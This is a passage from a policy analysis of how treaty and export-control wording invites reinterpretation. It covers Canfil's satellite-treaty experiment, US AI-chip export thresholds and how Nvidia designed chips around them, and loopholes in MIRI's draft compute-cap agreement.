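Monitoring would have added almost nothing in either year, because the United States announced what it was doing. It published the Commerce Department's rule in full, and Ford's paper explained how his officials had proposed to measure a drone's top speed. The other members knew the facts and could disagree only about whether the Guidelines permitted the policy, and no body existed to settle that disagreement.

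The United States faced little penalty beyond criticism, and the criticism at home was weaker than in the ABM dispute. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the 2020 decision reckless, but the Senate had never approved the MTCR, so it could not accuse the president of changing terms it had approved. By 2025 some members of Congress instead supported a bill to abolish the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close allies. Unlike Reagan's space lasers, which had been years from a test, the drones were already in production and had customers waiting.

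The United States and China are more likely to reach an informal understanding on AI than a treaty with inspectors, and that understanding could easily contain a clause like the one on sovereign judgement. The drafters could limit the damage by replacing "rare occasions" with a number, say three exceptions a year, and requiring each government to notify the other before it uses one. A government could still announce that the limit no longer applied, but it could not describe a fourth exception as compliance. The drafters could also schedule a review of the technical thresholds, where governments could raise reasonable complaints about outdated ones.

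## An experiment on whether treaty wording predicts reinterpretation

The treaties at issue in the American drone sales, the Siberian radar and the other disputes differed in wording, but also in their parties, weapons and period. In the main part of *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil tried to isolate the effect of wording by giving 450 people with legal training randomly chosen versions of one invented treaty and asking whether it covered a new satellite.

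Participants who read a precise definition applied it firmly to familiar technology but not to unfamiliar technology. Those who read a looser definition leaned towards restriction in both cases, but disagreed much more. These results are useful evidence about how lawyers read treaties, but only indirect evidence about when governments reinterpret them.

### Who wants which reading

When a new technology appears, the state that leads in it prefers that existing treaties not cover it, while states that lag behind prefer that they do. If a treaty covers the technology, the lagging states can accuse the leader of a violation instead of having to offer it something in return for a new rule. Canfil expects the sharpest disputes in agreements that states consider too important to leave.

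The ABM negotiations only partly fit the theory. The United States was ahead in lasers and, as the theory predicts, quietly kept room for fixed land-based ones. But it was also the side that asked for a ban on mobile ones.

Canfil argues that wording limits how far states can act on these preferences, and that generality and vagueness have opposite effects. The word "airspace" is both general, because it covers the air regardless of what flies through it, and vague, because no treaty sets its upper limit. Aeroplanes plainly flew in airspace, but whether satellites did depended on where it ended. When Sputnik passed over other countries in 1957, no government formally protested, and states came to treat orbit as outside national airspace. Canfil discussed the move from air law to space law, one of the cases in his doctoral research, in a *Student Spotlight* interview with Udensiva-Brenner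 (2019).

He borrows his account of general words, such as "vehicles" in his park example, from linguistics. People decide whether a general term applies by asking "Is X a type of Y?", and the answers form chains. A drone, for example, is a type of aircraft, and an aircraft is a type of vehicle. If international law permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, as the Lotus principle holds, a broader prohibition leaves states fewer permitted actions. A vague term doesn't favor restriction in this way, because it supports a strict reading and a lenient one about equally well, so each state can pick the one it likes.

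Political scientists have mostly held that precise rules improve compliance, because a state bound by an imprecise rule can choose a convenient meaning. People outside the field often think that legal rules always fall behind technology, however the law is worded. Canfil predicts that a precise rule will be the strictest kind for technology its drafters knew about and the least strict for technology they didn't, while a general rule will be moderately strict for both. He also predicts that lawyers will reach much the same conclusion whether or not their client wants a lenient answer, because a reading that nobody else finds credible helps the client little.

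### The satellite contest

Canfil registered his hypotheses in July 2020 and ran the experiment in several rounds from August 2020 to 2025. He presented it as a writing contest with about USD 25,000 in prizes for clear and persuasive legal briefs, and recruited participants mainly through national security law societies at five American law schools.

Canfil describes the participants as trained legal professionals, which overstates their experience. *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* reports that their median age was 25 and that 60 per cent were still students. The article reports that 41 per cent had practice experience, but the appendix counts anyone who had graduated or reached the third year of law school as a practitioner. The participants' median score on the law school admission test was in the 96th percentile. They also took the task seriously, with the median participant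 spending more than two hours on an exercise meant to take thirty minutes.

The scenario is set in 2039, when orbits have become overcrowded. Every country has ratified the ten-year-old Orbital Convention, which allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. The treaty has no procedure for withdrawal or for settling disputes. One country has used up its quota of restricted satellites and invented a new satellite called XNS, which it can lawfully launch only if XNS counts as permitted.

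Canfil varied three things at random, which produced eight versions of the case:

- **The satellite.** The ordinary XNS differed from earlier satellites only in small ways and followed a repeating path around the Earth. The new XNS followed a path that never exactly repeated, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. Real spacecraft have used such orbits, but few people outside the field know of them.
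- **The treaty.** Article II set out four criteria for a restricted satellite. For the centre of the orbit, the precise version used the term "planetary barycenter", the common centre of mass of a planet and whatever orbits it. The imprecise version referred to a "gravitational centerpoint". Canfil took such pairs from WordNet, a database that records which English terms name broader categories than others.
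- **The client.** Some participants advised a neutral registration authority that wanted an unbiased assessment. The rest advised the government that had invented XNS, which called it a "top national priority".

Each participant classified the satellite, rated their confidence and wrote a brief. Canfil combined the classification and confidence rating into a score from −3 (certain that XNS was permitted) to 3 (certain that it was restricted).

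### What the participants concluded

Adding up the coefficients in Canfil's appendix gives these average readings for participants who advised the neutral client:

| Treaty wording | Ordinary satellite | New satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Imprecise | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The results for the ordinary satellite support the older view. Precise wording made readings 1.6 points more restrictive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.1. For the new satellite, it made them 3.2 points less restrictive. The main statistical result is the difference between these two effects, which is −4.8 points, with an interval of −5.5 to −4.1. That difference is very large on a scale six points long, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

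The experiment's design partly guaranteed the result for precise wording. The precise treaty referred to a planet, and the new satellite orbited something other than a planet, so a careful reader had good reason to conclude that the treaty did not cover it. Canfil can rightly answer that drafters never know which feature an invention will change, and that every specific term gives inventors another way to avoid the treaty, but the experiment cannot show how often real inventions change a feature that the treaty mentions.

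Canfil also did not test generality separately from vagueness. Two of the four criteria in the imprecise treaty were more general than their precise counterparts and the other two were vaguer, so no participant read a treaty with only one of these traits. He mixed them deliberately to make the test harder for his theory. He reasoned that if vagueness had been the stronger influence, participants advising the government would have tended towards the answer it wanted.

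On average, working for the government made readings only 0.26 points more lenient, with an interval from 0.60 points more lenient to 0.09 points stricter. In an appendix model that lets the client's influence vary between versions of the case, participants who read the imprecise treaty and judged the ordinary satellite moved 0.6 points towards their government's preference. That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance and may be due to chance, but this is the group in which supporters of the older view would expect an effect.

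Canfil calls the effect of general wording "convergent", meaning that the two clients received similar advice on average, but individual participants disagreed widely. Among the 239 people who read the imprecise treaty, readings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points after statistical adjustment. With an average only slightly above zero, that spread would be consistent with roughly two participants calling XNS restricted for every one who called it permitted. The regression results imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points among those who read the precise treaty. They agreed with one another more, though for the new satellite they agreed that the treaty didn't apply.

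About 47 per cent of participants took part in 2024 or 2025, when they could have asked a chatbot to write the brief. Canfil blocked copying and pasting, but participants could still have photographed the text with a phone and given it to a chatbot. Chatbot use probably does not explain the main result, because the result barely changed when he left out any single round.

### How they defended their advice

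The briefs, about 280,000 words, contain some evidence of why people read the treaty as they did. Canfil analysed them with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. He could then compare the topics across versions of the case.

Canfil finds two routes to a restrictive reading. The first is the psychological effect of general terms. Participants who judged the new satellite, XNS, under the imprecise treaty were far more likely to reason by analogy, arguing that treating it like earlier satellites was fair and in keeping with the drafters' intentions. Those who judged it under the precise treaty tended to argue that only a formal amendment could restrict it. Canfil suggests that a treaty's wording may even affect how new a technology seems.

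The second route is the wish to keep the client from looking noncompliant. Among participants who recommended restriction, those advising the neutral authority relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy. One adviser told the government that this was "probably not the type of edge case for which lobbying could make a difference". Another warned that classifying XNS as permitted would encourage other countries to test the treaty's limits.

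A concern for credibility doesn't always favour restriction. Some participants who advised the neutral authority under the precise treaty argued that it would lose credibility if it stretched the text to cover XNS. One added that doing so would punish a country for innovating. The participants who raised credibility all seem to have feared defending a reading that others would find implausible, whether or not that reading covered XNS.

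The evidence for the second route has two weaknesses. First, four of the briefs excerpted in the appendix use almost the same phrase about jeopardising "our national credibility", and another mentions the country's desire to keep its credibility. The government's instructions may have raised the subject, in which case participants were partly repeating them. Second, when Canfil tested whether features of the briefs, including references to credibility, explained the effects of the treaty and technology on people's readings, he found little sign that they did, so the briefs are better evidence of how participants justified their advice than of what caused it.

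### From a lawyer's reading to a government's decision

Participants lost nothing if their advice disappointed the imaginary government they were advising. The prizes rewarded clarity, logic and persuasiveness, and a senior law professor was among the judges. Canfil treats the small effect of the client as a sign that people would not give convenient but implausible advice even for money. It may equally show that the law students wrote what they thought a law professor would favor.

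Real governments can also choose their lawyers. If a third of competent lawyers would read a general rule leniently, a government that wants a lenient reading needs to appoint only one of them to the right office. The Reagan administration got its lenient reading of the ABM Treaty from Abraham Sofaer, even though the American delegation's own legal adviser rejected it. Canfil acknowledges that some governments ask their lawyers only to justify decisions already made, and that an executive order signed by Trump forbids government lawyers to contradict the president or the attorney general on questions of law. He thinks this drives out good advisers and leads governments into damaging mistakes, but does not change what most lawyers regard as a credible reading. Even so, a government can act on a reading that most lawyers reject.

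He also expects his findings to apply across countries because lawyers everywhere learn similar methods. The experiment gives this limited support. About 40 participants came from autocracies and about 27 were Chinese citizens, nearly all with some training at American law schools. According to the appendix, participants from autocracies who read the imprecise treaty leaned an estimated 0.9 points further towards their government client than its other readers did. The interval around that estimate runs from 3.0 points further to 1.2 points less, so it is very weak evidence either way. This uncertainty matters for any agreement on AI with China, whose government lawyers might respond to wording as the American students did or quite differently.

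The experiment is better at estimating how a reinterpretation would be received. Foreign ministries, legislators and their lawyers must judge whether a government's argument is respectable, and their first reaction may resemble the participants'. Senators made Reagan's broad reading politically difficult partly because they found it legally weak. But a bad reception deters a government only if it has consequences. The United States faced few for its drone decisions, though many observers found the legal argument poor.

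The drone decisions also show the risk of predicting from a single clause. Under Canfil's theory, the precise definition should have been hard to avoid, but in 2020 the United States relied instead on the looser wording about exceptions. An analyst who wants to predict scope-stretching has to read the whole agreement and look for its weakest clause.

### Conceding, hiding or arguing

*System Shocks*, Canfil's 2021 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, deals more directly with the decisions of real governments. It combines seven case studies, based on thousands of pages of declassified records, with two randomised experiments. One of the experiments was presumably an early version of the satellite contest, whose first rounds took place in 2020.

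In the dissertation, Canfil observes that military breakthroughs often cause no legal dispute. States sometimes accept that an old rule covers their new technology, and sometimes hide the technology instead of defending it. When they do argue for a lenient reading, the stronger state doesn't always win. Canfil attributes much of this to the wording of commitments, because wording determines which excuses sound credible.

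His finding about hidden technology poses a problem for treaty drafters, because better wording could turn scope-stretching into concealed violation. If a general rule leaves a government with no respectable argument that its new weapon is legal, the government may give the weapon up, or it may want the weapon badly enough to build it in secret. That can still be progress, because secrecy is expensive and exposure is embarrassing, but the other parties will find the weapon harder to detect.

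### How to test a forecast

Canfil chose his historical cases knowing how they had ended, so they can illustrate the theory without showing how well someone could have used it to predict those outcomes. The satellite contest tested predictions that he had registered in advance, but only about participants' answers. A forecast of reinterpretation would have to give the probability that a named state will adopt a new reading of a named treaty by a certain date.

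Researchers could test such forecasts by pairing treaties with technologies that appeared after them. The list would need to include technologies that caused no legal dispute. For example, nobody contested the legality of stealth aircraft, even though only the United States had them for decades. People who did not know the outcomes would rate how general and vague each treaty was. The researchers would then turn the ratings into probabilities and compare them with what happened.

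A standard way to compare forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose ten out of 100 pairs led to a reinterpretation. A forecaster who gave every pair a 10 per cent chance would score 0.090. A second forecaster uses the wording to pick out 20 risky pairs and gives each a 30 per cent chance, and six of them lead to reinterpretation. She gives each of the other 80 a 5 per cent chance, and four of them do. She has found most of the reinterpretations in a fifth of the pairs, yet her score is 0.080, only slightly better than the first forecaster's. Telling skill from luck would therefore take a long list of pairs, far more than seven case studies can provide.

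A harder test for forecasts based on treaty wording is to compare them with forecasts based only on motive. Reagan's missile-defence speech of 1983 and the American drone proposal of 2018 were both strong signs that a reinterpretation might come, and forecasters could have recognised them without analysing the wording. Wording is probably more useful for predicting which clause a government will try to reinterpret, and motive for predicting whether and when it will try. Researchers could check this by giving some forecasters only the treaty texts, others only the budgets and diplomatic history, and a third group both.

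Hindsight is a problem for historical tests, because most experts know what happened to the ABM Treaty. Researchers could get around this by disguising real treaties, as Canfil disguised his legal question. They would change the names and hardware but keep the original sentence structure, then see whether lawyers find the arguments that governments later used. Forecasts about current agreements would avoid hindsight, but researchers might wait decades for enough reinterpretations to score them. They could get results sooner by forecasting smaller events, such as whether a government will raise a particular definition in a consultative commission.

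### Two possible rules for AI

Now compare two rules that an AI agreement might contain:

> A. No training run above 10^24 FLOP.
>
> B. No development of more capable AI systems by any method.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, so rule A sets a precise limit of a trillion trillion operations for training any model. Rule B applies to methods generally but describes capability vaguely.

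Canfil's theory ranks rule A higher for the kind of training its drafters had in mind. If a government trains a model in the usual way with ten times the permitted computation, its lawyers have almost no basis for arguing that it complied with rule A. Under rule B, they could argue that the new model is no more capable than existing ones because it is better at mathematics but worse at translation.

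The ranking reverses for methods the drafters did not foresee. Developers already improve the performance of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. This takes no further training, so rule A would not limit it. The words "by any method" in rule B make it much harder to argue that the practice is allowed. A state might still claim that giving an old system more time does not count as developing one. Judging by the satellite contest, most lawyers would probably lean towards restriction, but a sizeable minority might not.

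The theory does not cover whether inspectors could check compliance with either rule. Rule A at least gives them a quantity to estimate, but under rule B they could know every fact about a model and still be unable to say whether it was "more capable", because the parties had never agreed what that meant.

A rule can be general without being vague, so drafters could keep "by any method" and replace "more capable" with a named reference model and a list of tests on which no new system may outscore it. This rule would be easier to apply than rule B and harder to design around than rule A. The tests would be its weak point, because a state could train a system to do badly on them and well on everything else. AI has also improved so fast that the parties would have to replace the tests often.

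Canfil expects a state that is confident of keeping its technological lead to prefer narrow rules, since weaker states then have to ask for a new agreement each time the technology changes. Early drafts of an AI limit might therefore show which government expects to benefit from its gaps. But a government may also prefer a FLOP number to "any method" simply because inspectors can check it.

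## American chip export controls: products designed around a numerical limit

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it defines those chips by numerical thresholds. American officials want to slow China's military use of AI, but they can't measure that use, so they restrict hardware performance as a measurable proxy.

These controls are a fairly easy test of a numerical limit, because a single government wrote the definitions, can change them without anyone's consent, and can imprison people who break the rules. China never agreed to the limit, so it has no obligation that it could reinterpret. American chip companies were the first to adapt, above all Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips and had been earning 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China. A treaty limit would face similar commercial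 pressure, and each party could block changes to it.

### The two-part test of 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the first definition of a controlled chip. Each chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it processed. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

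The second condition covered connection speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow connections hold back the whole group. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by missing either one.

Nvidia kept its chips' processing power and slowed the connections between them. By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it cut the connection speed of its newer H100 from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and called the result the H800. Nvidia could start early because the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need export licences.

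The bureau had anticipated that a company might slow a chip with a software lock that buyers could remove, so its rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia accordingly said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Russia and the United States had similarly disagreed about whether a converted bomber could carry nuclear weapons again.

The slower connections were a modest handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips. V3 became the basis for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, more than a year after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China.

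### The replacement and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a new definition on 17 October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips had proved nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. The bureau dropped the connection speed from the definition, as a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. It kept the processing score, which it renamed total processing performance (TPP). A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under the strictest controls.

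A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones that each scored under 4,800. The strictest controls therefore also covered data-centre chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. A middle band covered somewhat weaker chips, which companies could sell to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections.

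The table shows the results of both tests for Nvidia's chips. The speeds exclude sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised figures and that the 2022 rule instructed exporters to ignore.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Score (× 16) | Connection speed (GB/s) | Strict controls of 2022 | Strict controls of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
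| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside | Outside |

The first rule let a chip exceed one threshold by any amount as long as it stayed under the other. The H800 was therefore legal to sell even though it scored more than three times the 4,800 threshold, which is the clearest evidence that the rule's test was badly designed.

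Reports of the H20 appeared in November 2023, about three weeks after the bureau released the new rule. The chip's score of 2,368 was far below the strict line but only 32 points below the middle band, in which Nvidia would have had to notify the government. That band started at 2,400 for chips of the H20's density. It also covered chips that scored 1,600 or more if their density was at least 3.2, but the H20's was about 2.9 because it was a full-sized H100 with much of its processing switched off.

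The new rule no longer restricted connection speed, so Nvidia also gave the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-per-second connection. Its memory was faster than the H100's. A finished model often produces text only as fast as the chip can read the model's stored numbers from memory, so the H20 was very good for running models, though poor for training them. Its strength at running models became more valuable in late 2024, when developers began improving results by letting models compute for longer on each problem.

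These numbers still left some room for interpretation. The bureau conceded that its 2022 instructions had led to inconsistent calculations and rewrote them. It also exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", so their legal status depended partly on how the seller described them. Nvidia soon released a Chinese version of its best gaming chip, slowed just enough to score below 4,800.

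In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to stay under the limit and it still gave China AI capability, she would "control it the very next day." The Biden administration left office 13 months later without restricting the H20. The Trump administration required a licence for it in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

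### Smugglers and rented chips

Chinese buyers who still wanted the fastest chips after October 2023 had to smuggle them or rent them abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody has a direct count, so the range is wide.

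Legal sales of chips designed around the limit probably supplied China with about as much computing power in 2024 as smuggling did. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there that year. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, their total processing power was nearly the same as that of the H20s, though both chip counts are rough.

Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the group set up dummy servers to deceive auditors. If that is true, an inspection that only counted servers would not have detected the diversion.

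Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to Dell and Supermicro about where servers with Nvidia chips would go. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites the case as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, in a section that the paper says an AI model largely wrote. The paper recommends strict American export controls instead. But the leaks it describes are in the export controls, so they are at least as much evidence against its own proposal.

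Renting chips was harder to stop because it was mostly legal. The controls applied to shipments of chips, and a Chinese company that used chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet received no shipment. Dodge and Hochberg also mention a Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

Renting can also provide cover for smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. UA.News' *US tightens controls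 on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has demanded to know why the Commerce Department did nothing after a classified warning about the company in May. If there was such a warning, the failure was in enforcement, and a better definition of a restricted chip would not have helped.

### Licences for the H200 and a rule on remote access

The Trump administration reversed its H20 decision within about three months. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Few sales followed, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October.

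On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The Justice Department announced the Texas guilty plea the same day. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its score is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the bureau wrote the new policy into its regulations, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed. Nvidia said in February that it had licences for small quantities but had not yet earned any revenue from them.

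On 16 November 2026, the bureau issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing, which took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together towards this limit. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for some American companies.

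Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take 750 such chips about five months instead of two. A developer could still train a model of that size without exceeding the limit, though more slowly, because the rule restricts how much computing power a customer has at one time, not the total computation in a training run.

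The most obvious ways to evade the new rule exploit its definitions. A customer could rent 700 chips at each of several sites and deny that the sites share workloads. It could also claim the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a data centre operator would have to look at the customer's work to tell them apart. The law enforcement exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same weakness.

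Exporters must keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers, and must treat a refusal to supply this information as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two sets of records could expose a supplier that had more chips than its declared customers needed.

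### Who moves the line

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the United States never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so it has no fixed standard for judging proposed changes to its compute thresholds, and governments renegotiate them as domestic priorities shift. The paper's main evidence is the reversals since 2025. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Biden administration's worldwide framework for chip exports, it stressed the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy. The paper objects that the department barely discussed the weapons risks that the framework was supposed to reduce.

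The H200 decision left the 4,800 threshold in place but changed how the government reviews applications to exceed it. The government made a similar change for large drones in 2020, keeping the missile regime's 500-kilogram threshold. Anyone tracking only the thresholds would have missed both changes.

Domestic politics has also tightened the controls. The same administration that licensed the H200 restricted remote access, and the bureau said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau's choice to publicly attribute its own rule to others suggests a fight within the government over who controls the policy. That fits Gupta and Reddie's account, even though the outcome was stricter.

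Gupta and Reddie also argue that the thresholds miss many dangerous systems. The Ukrainian military uses small models on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with the controls. The Ukrainian example is stronger, because no plausible limit on large data-centre chips would cover such hardware. DeepSeek's H800s complied only because the 2022 test was poorly written. Gupta and Reddie would judge systems by their intended use and demonstrated ability to cause harm, measured by frequently updated tests. These criteria would be closer to what governments care about, but much harder for them to agree on than a chip's score.

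In *Part III* of a report series on verification devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) defend numerical thresholds. They accept that every threshold is imperfect but argue that governments can keep monitoring and renegotiating it. They think the limit has to keep up only with the most advanced systems, because efficiency improvements also help whoever has the most computing power. They cite the October 2023 revision as evidence that this approach can work, writing that it appeared to cover the relevant chips and led smuggling to replace legal circumvention.

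This is right about the H800 but overlooks the H20, which Nvidia was selling legally in large numbers until the month of the report. Still, the second redesign reduced performance far more than the first. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power, while the H20 kept only about 15 per cent. By that measure, the revised controls worked for training, but much less well for running finished models.

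### How fast the government revised its rules

A company can sell a redesigned chip until the government changes the rule, so the speed of the government's response matters. Each interval below runs from the first public sign of a gap to the government's first effective response.

| Gap | First public sign | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slow connections (A800, later H800) | November 2022 | New definition, October 2023 | 11 months |
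| Slower chips with fast memory and connections (H20) | November 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 17 months |
| Chips rented abroad | October 2023 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 37 months |

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted credible reports that Chinese companies were remotely using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible restrictions. The Biden framework of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to many of the countries involved, but the Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

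Nvidia, by comparison, was offering or preparing a redesigned chip within about a month of each new definition. The government had the legal power to respond at once, but it took longer because officials had to learn how useful the new chips were, settle their disagreements and listen to companies that would lose money. A treaty would add a foreign government with its own reasons for delay. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to add novichok to its lists, and a limit on chips would also have to keep up with products that change every year or two.

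The American government's fastest way to restrict a chip was to send the company a letter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. The requirement took effect without the bureau first writing a new general definition. The parties to an AI agreement could give a technical body a similar power to restrict a product for a few months while the parties negotiate a permanent rule.

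Stopping sales does not affect chips that buyers already have. Chinese companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800s during 2023, partly because they expected tighter controls, and kept the chips they received before the new rule applied. DeepSeek could train V3 on H800s long after sales had stopped. The November 2026 rule handles this better than earlier ones because it can require a licence when a foreign data centre starts using chips it already owns to serve Chinese customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The threat of restrictions is most effective against companies that expect to keep buying American chips.

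## A draft agreement that caps training compute: what its definitions leave open

American chip controls limit what companies may sell, and a treaty could also cap the computation anyone uses to train a model. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, published a full draft of such an agreement and later revised it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose fifteen articles under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general AI. They concede that governments lack the political will for it. The draft is still a good test case because its definitions are detailed enough for a lawyer to search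 for loopholes.

### The limits and what they amount to

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, which is further training of a model after its main training, the limit is 10^23. Before any run above 10^22, a developer must disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest from May 2026, gives the same three thresholds.

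The agreement also covers any cluster of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined total of 1,280 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Each party would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities and register their chips. A separate article restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

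A Coalition Technical Body would run the system and adjust the thresholds, and an Executive Council would oversee it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

The ban is strict compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examined eight proposals and found that only four, including this one, gave thresholds. The other three set their bans between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold below that to leave room for improvements in training methods.

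An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, running at 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. It would take about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is too long for most purposes.

Less cautious assumptions shrink that margin. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, Scher and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^22 operations would take 7.3 days and reaching 10^24 would take two years. Newer chips that double their speed again on 4-bit numbers could cut the two years to about one, if training works at that precision. Shorter numbers help because the draft rates chips by total processing performance, which cancels out the speed gained, but counts training in plain operations. By contrast, a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^22 in 42 minutes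 and 10^24 in about three days.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

The thresholds apply to each training run, which the draft defines as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A government that wanted to use more than 10^24 FLOP could train a model with just under 10^22, save it, and start a new "run" from the saved file. A hundred such runs would use nearly 10^24 FLOP without any of them needing approval, and further runs would take the total past that. Each hundred runs would take the 10,000-chip data centre three days.

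The phrase "any computational process" is the best answer to this reading, since a hundred steps towards one model look like a single process. The treaty's purpose also supports treating them as one, and inspectors would be watching the chips in a declared facility. But the draft's article on chips expressly forbids parties to break up clusters to avoid registration, while its article on training has no similar rule against splitting runs. A lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to write such a rule and chose not to. Defenders of the broad reading of the ABM Treaty made the same kind of argument about words missing from Agreed Statement D.

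Negotiators could close most of this gap by counting all the computation that has gone into a model's parameters from the start. The EU's AI Act already uses a cumulative count for its threshold. A cumulative rule would still have to deal with models built from other models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get leading capabilities while staying under a training threshold. Three of them start from existing models: fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of several, and enlarging one. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the averaging takes almost no computation, and the developer can say that the averaging involved no optimisation.

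### Reinforcement learning, generated data and distillation

The definition of training names both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a party could hardly claim that either is excluded, and the dispute would be about how to count their compute.

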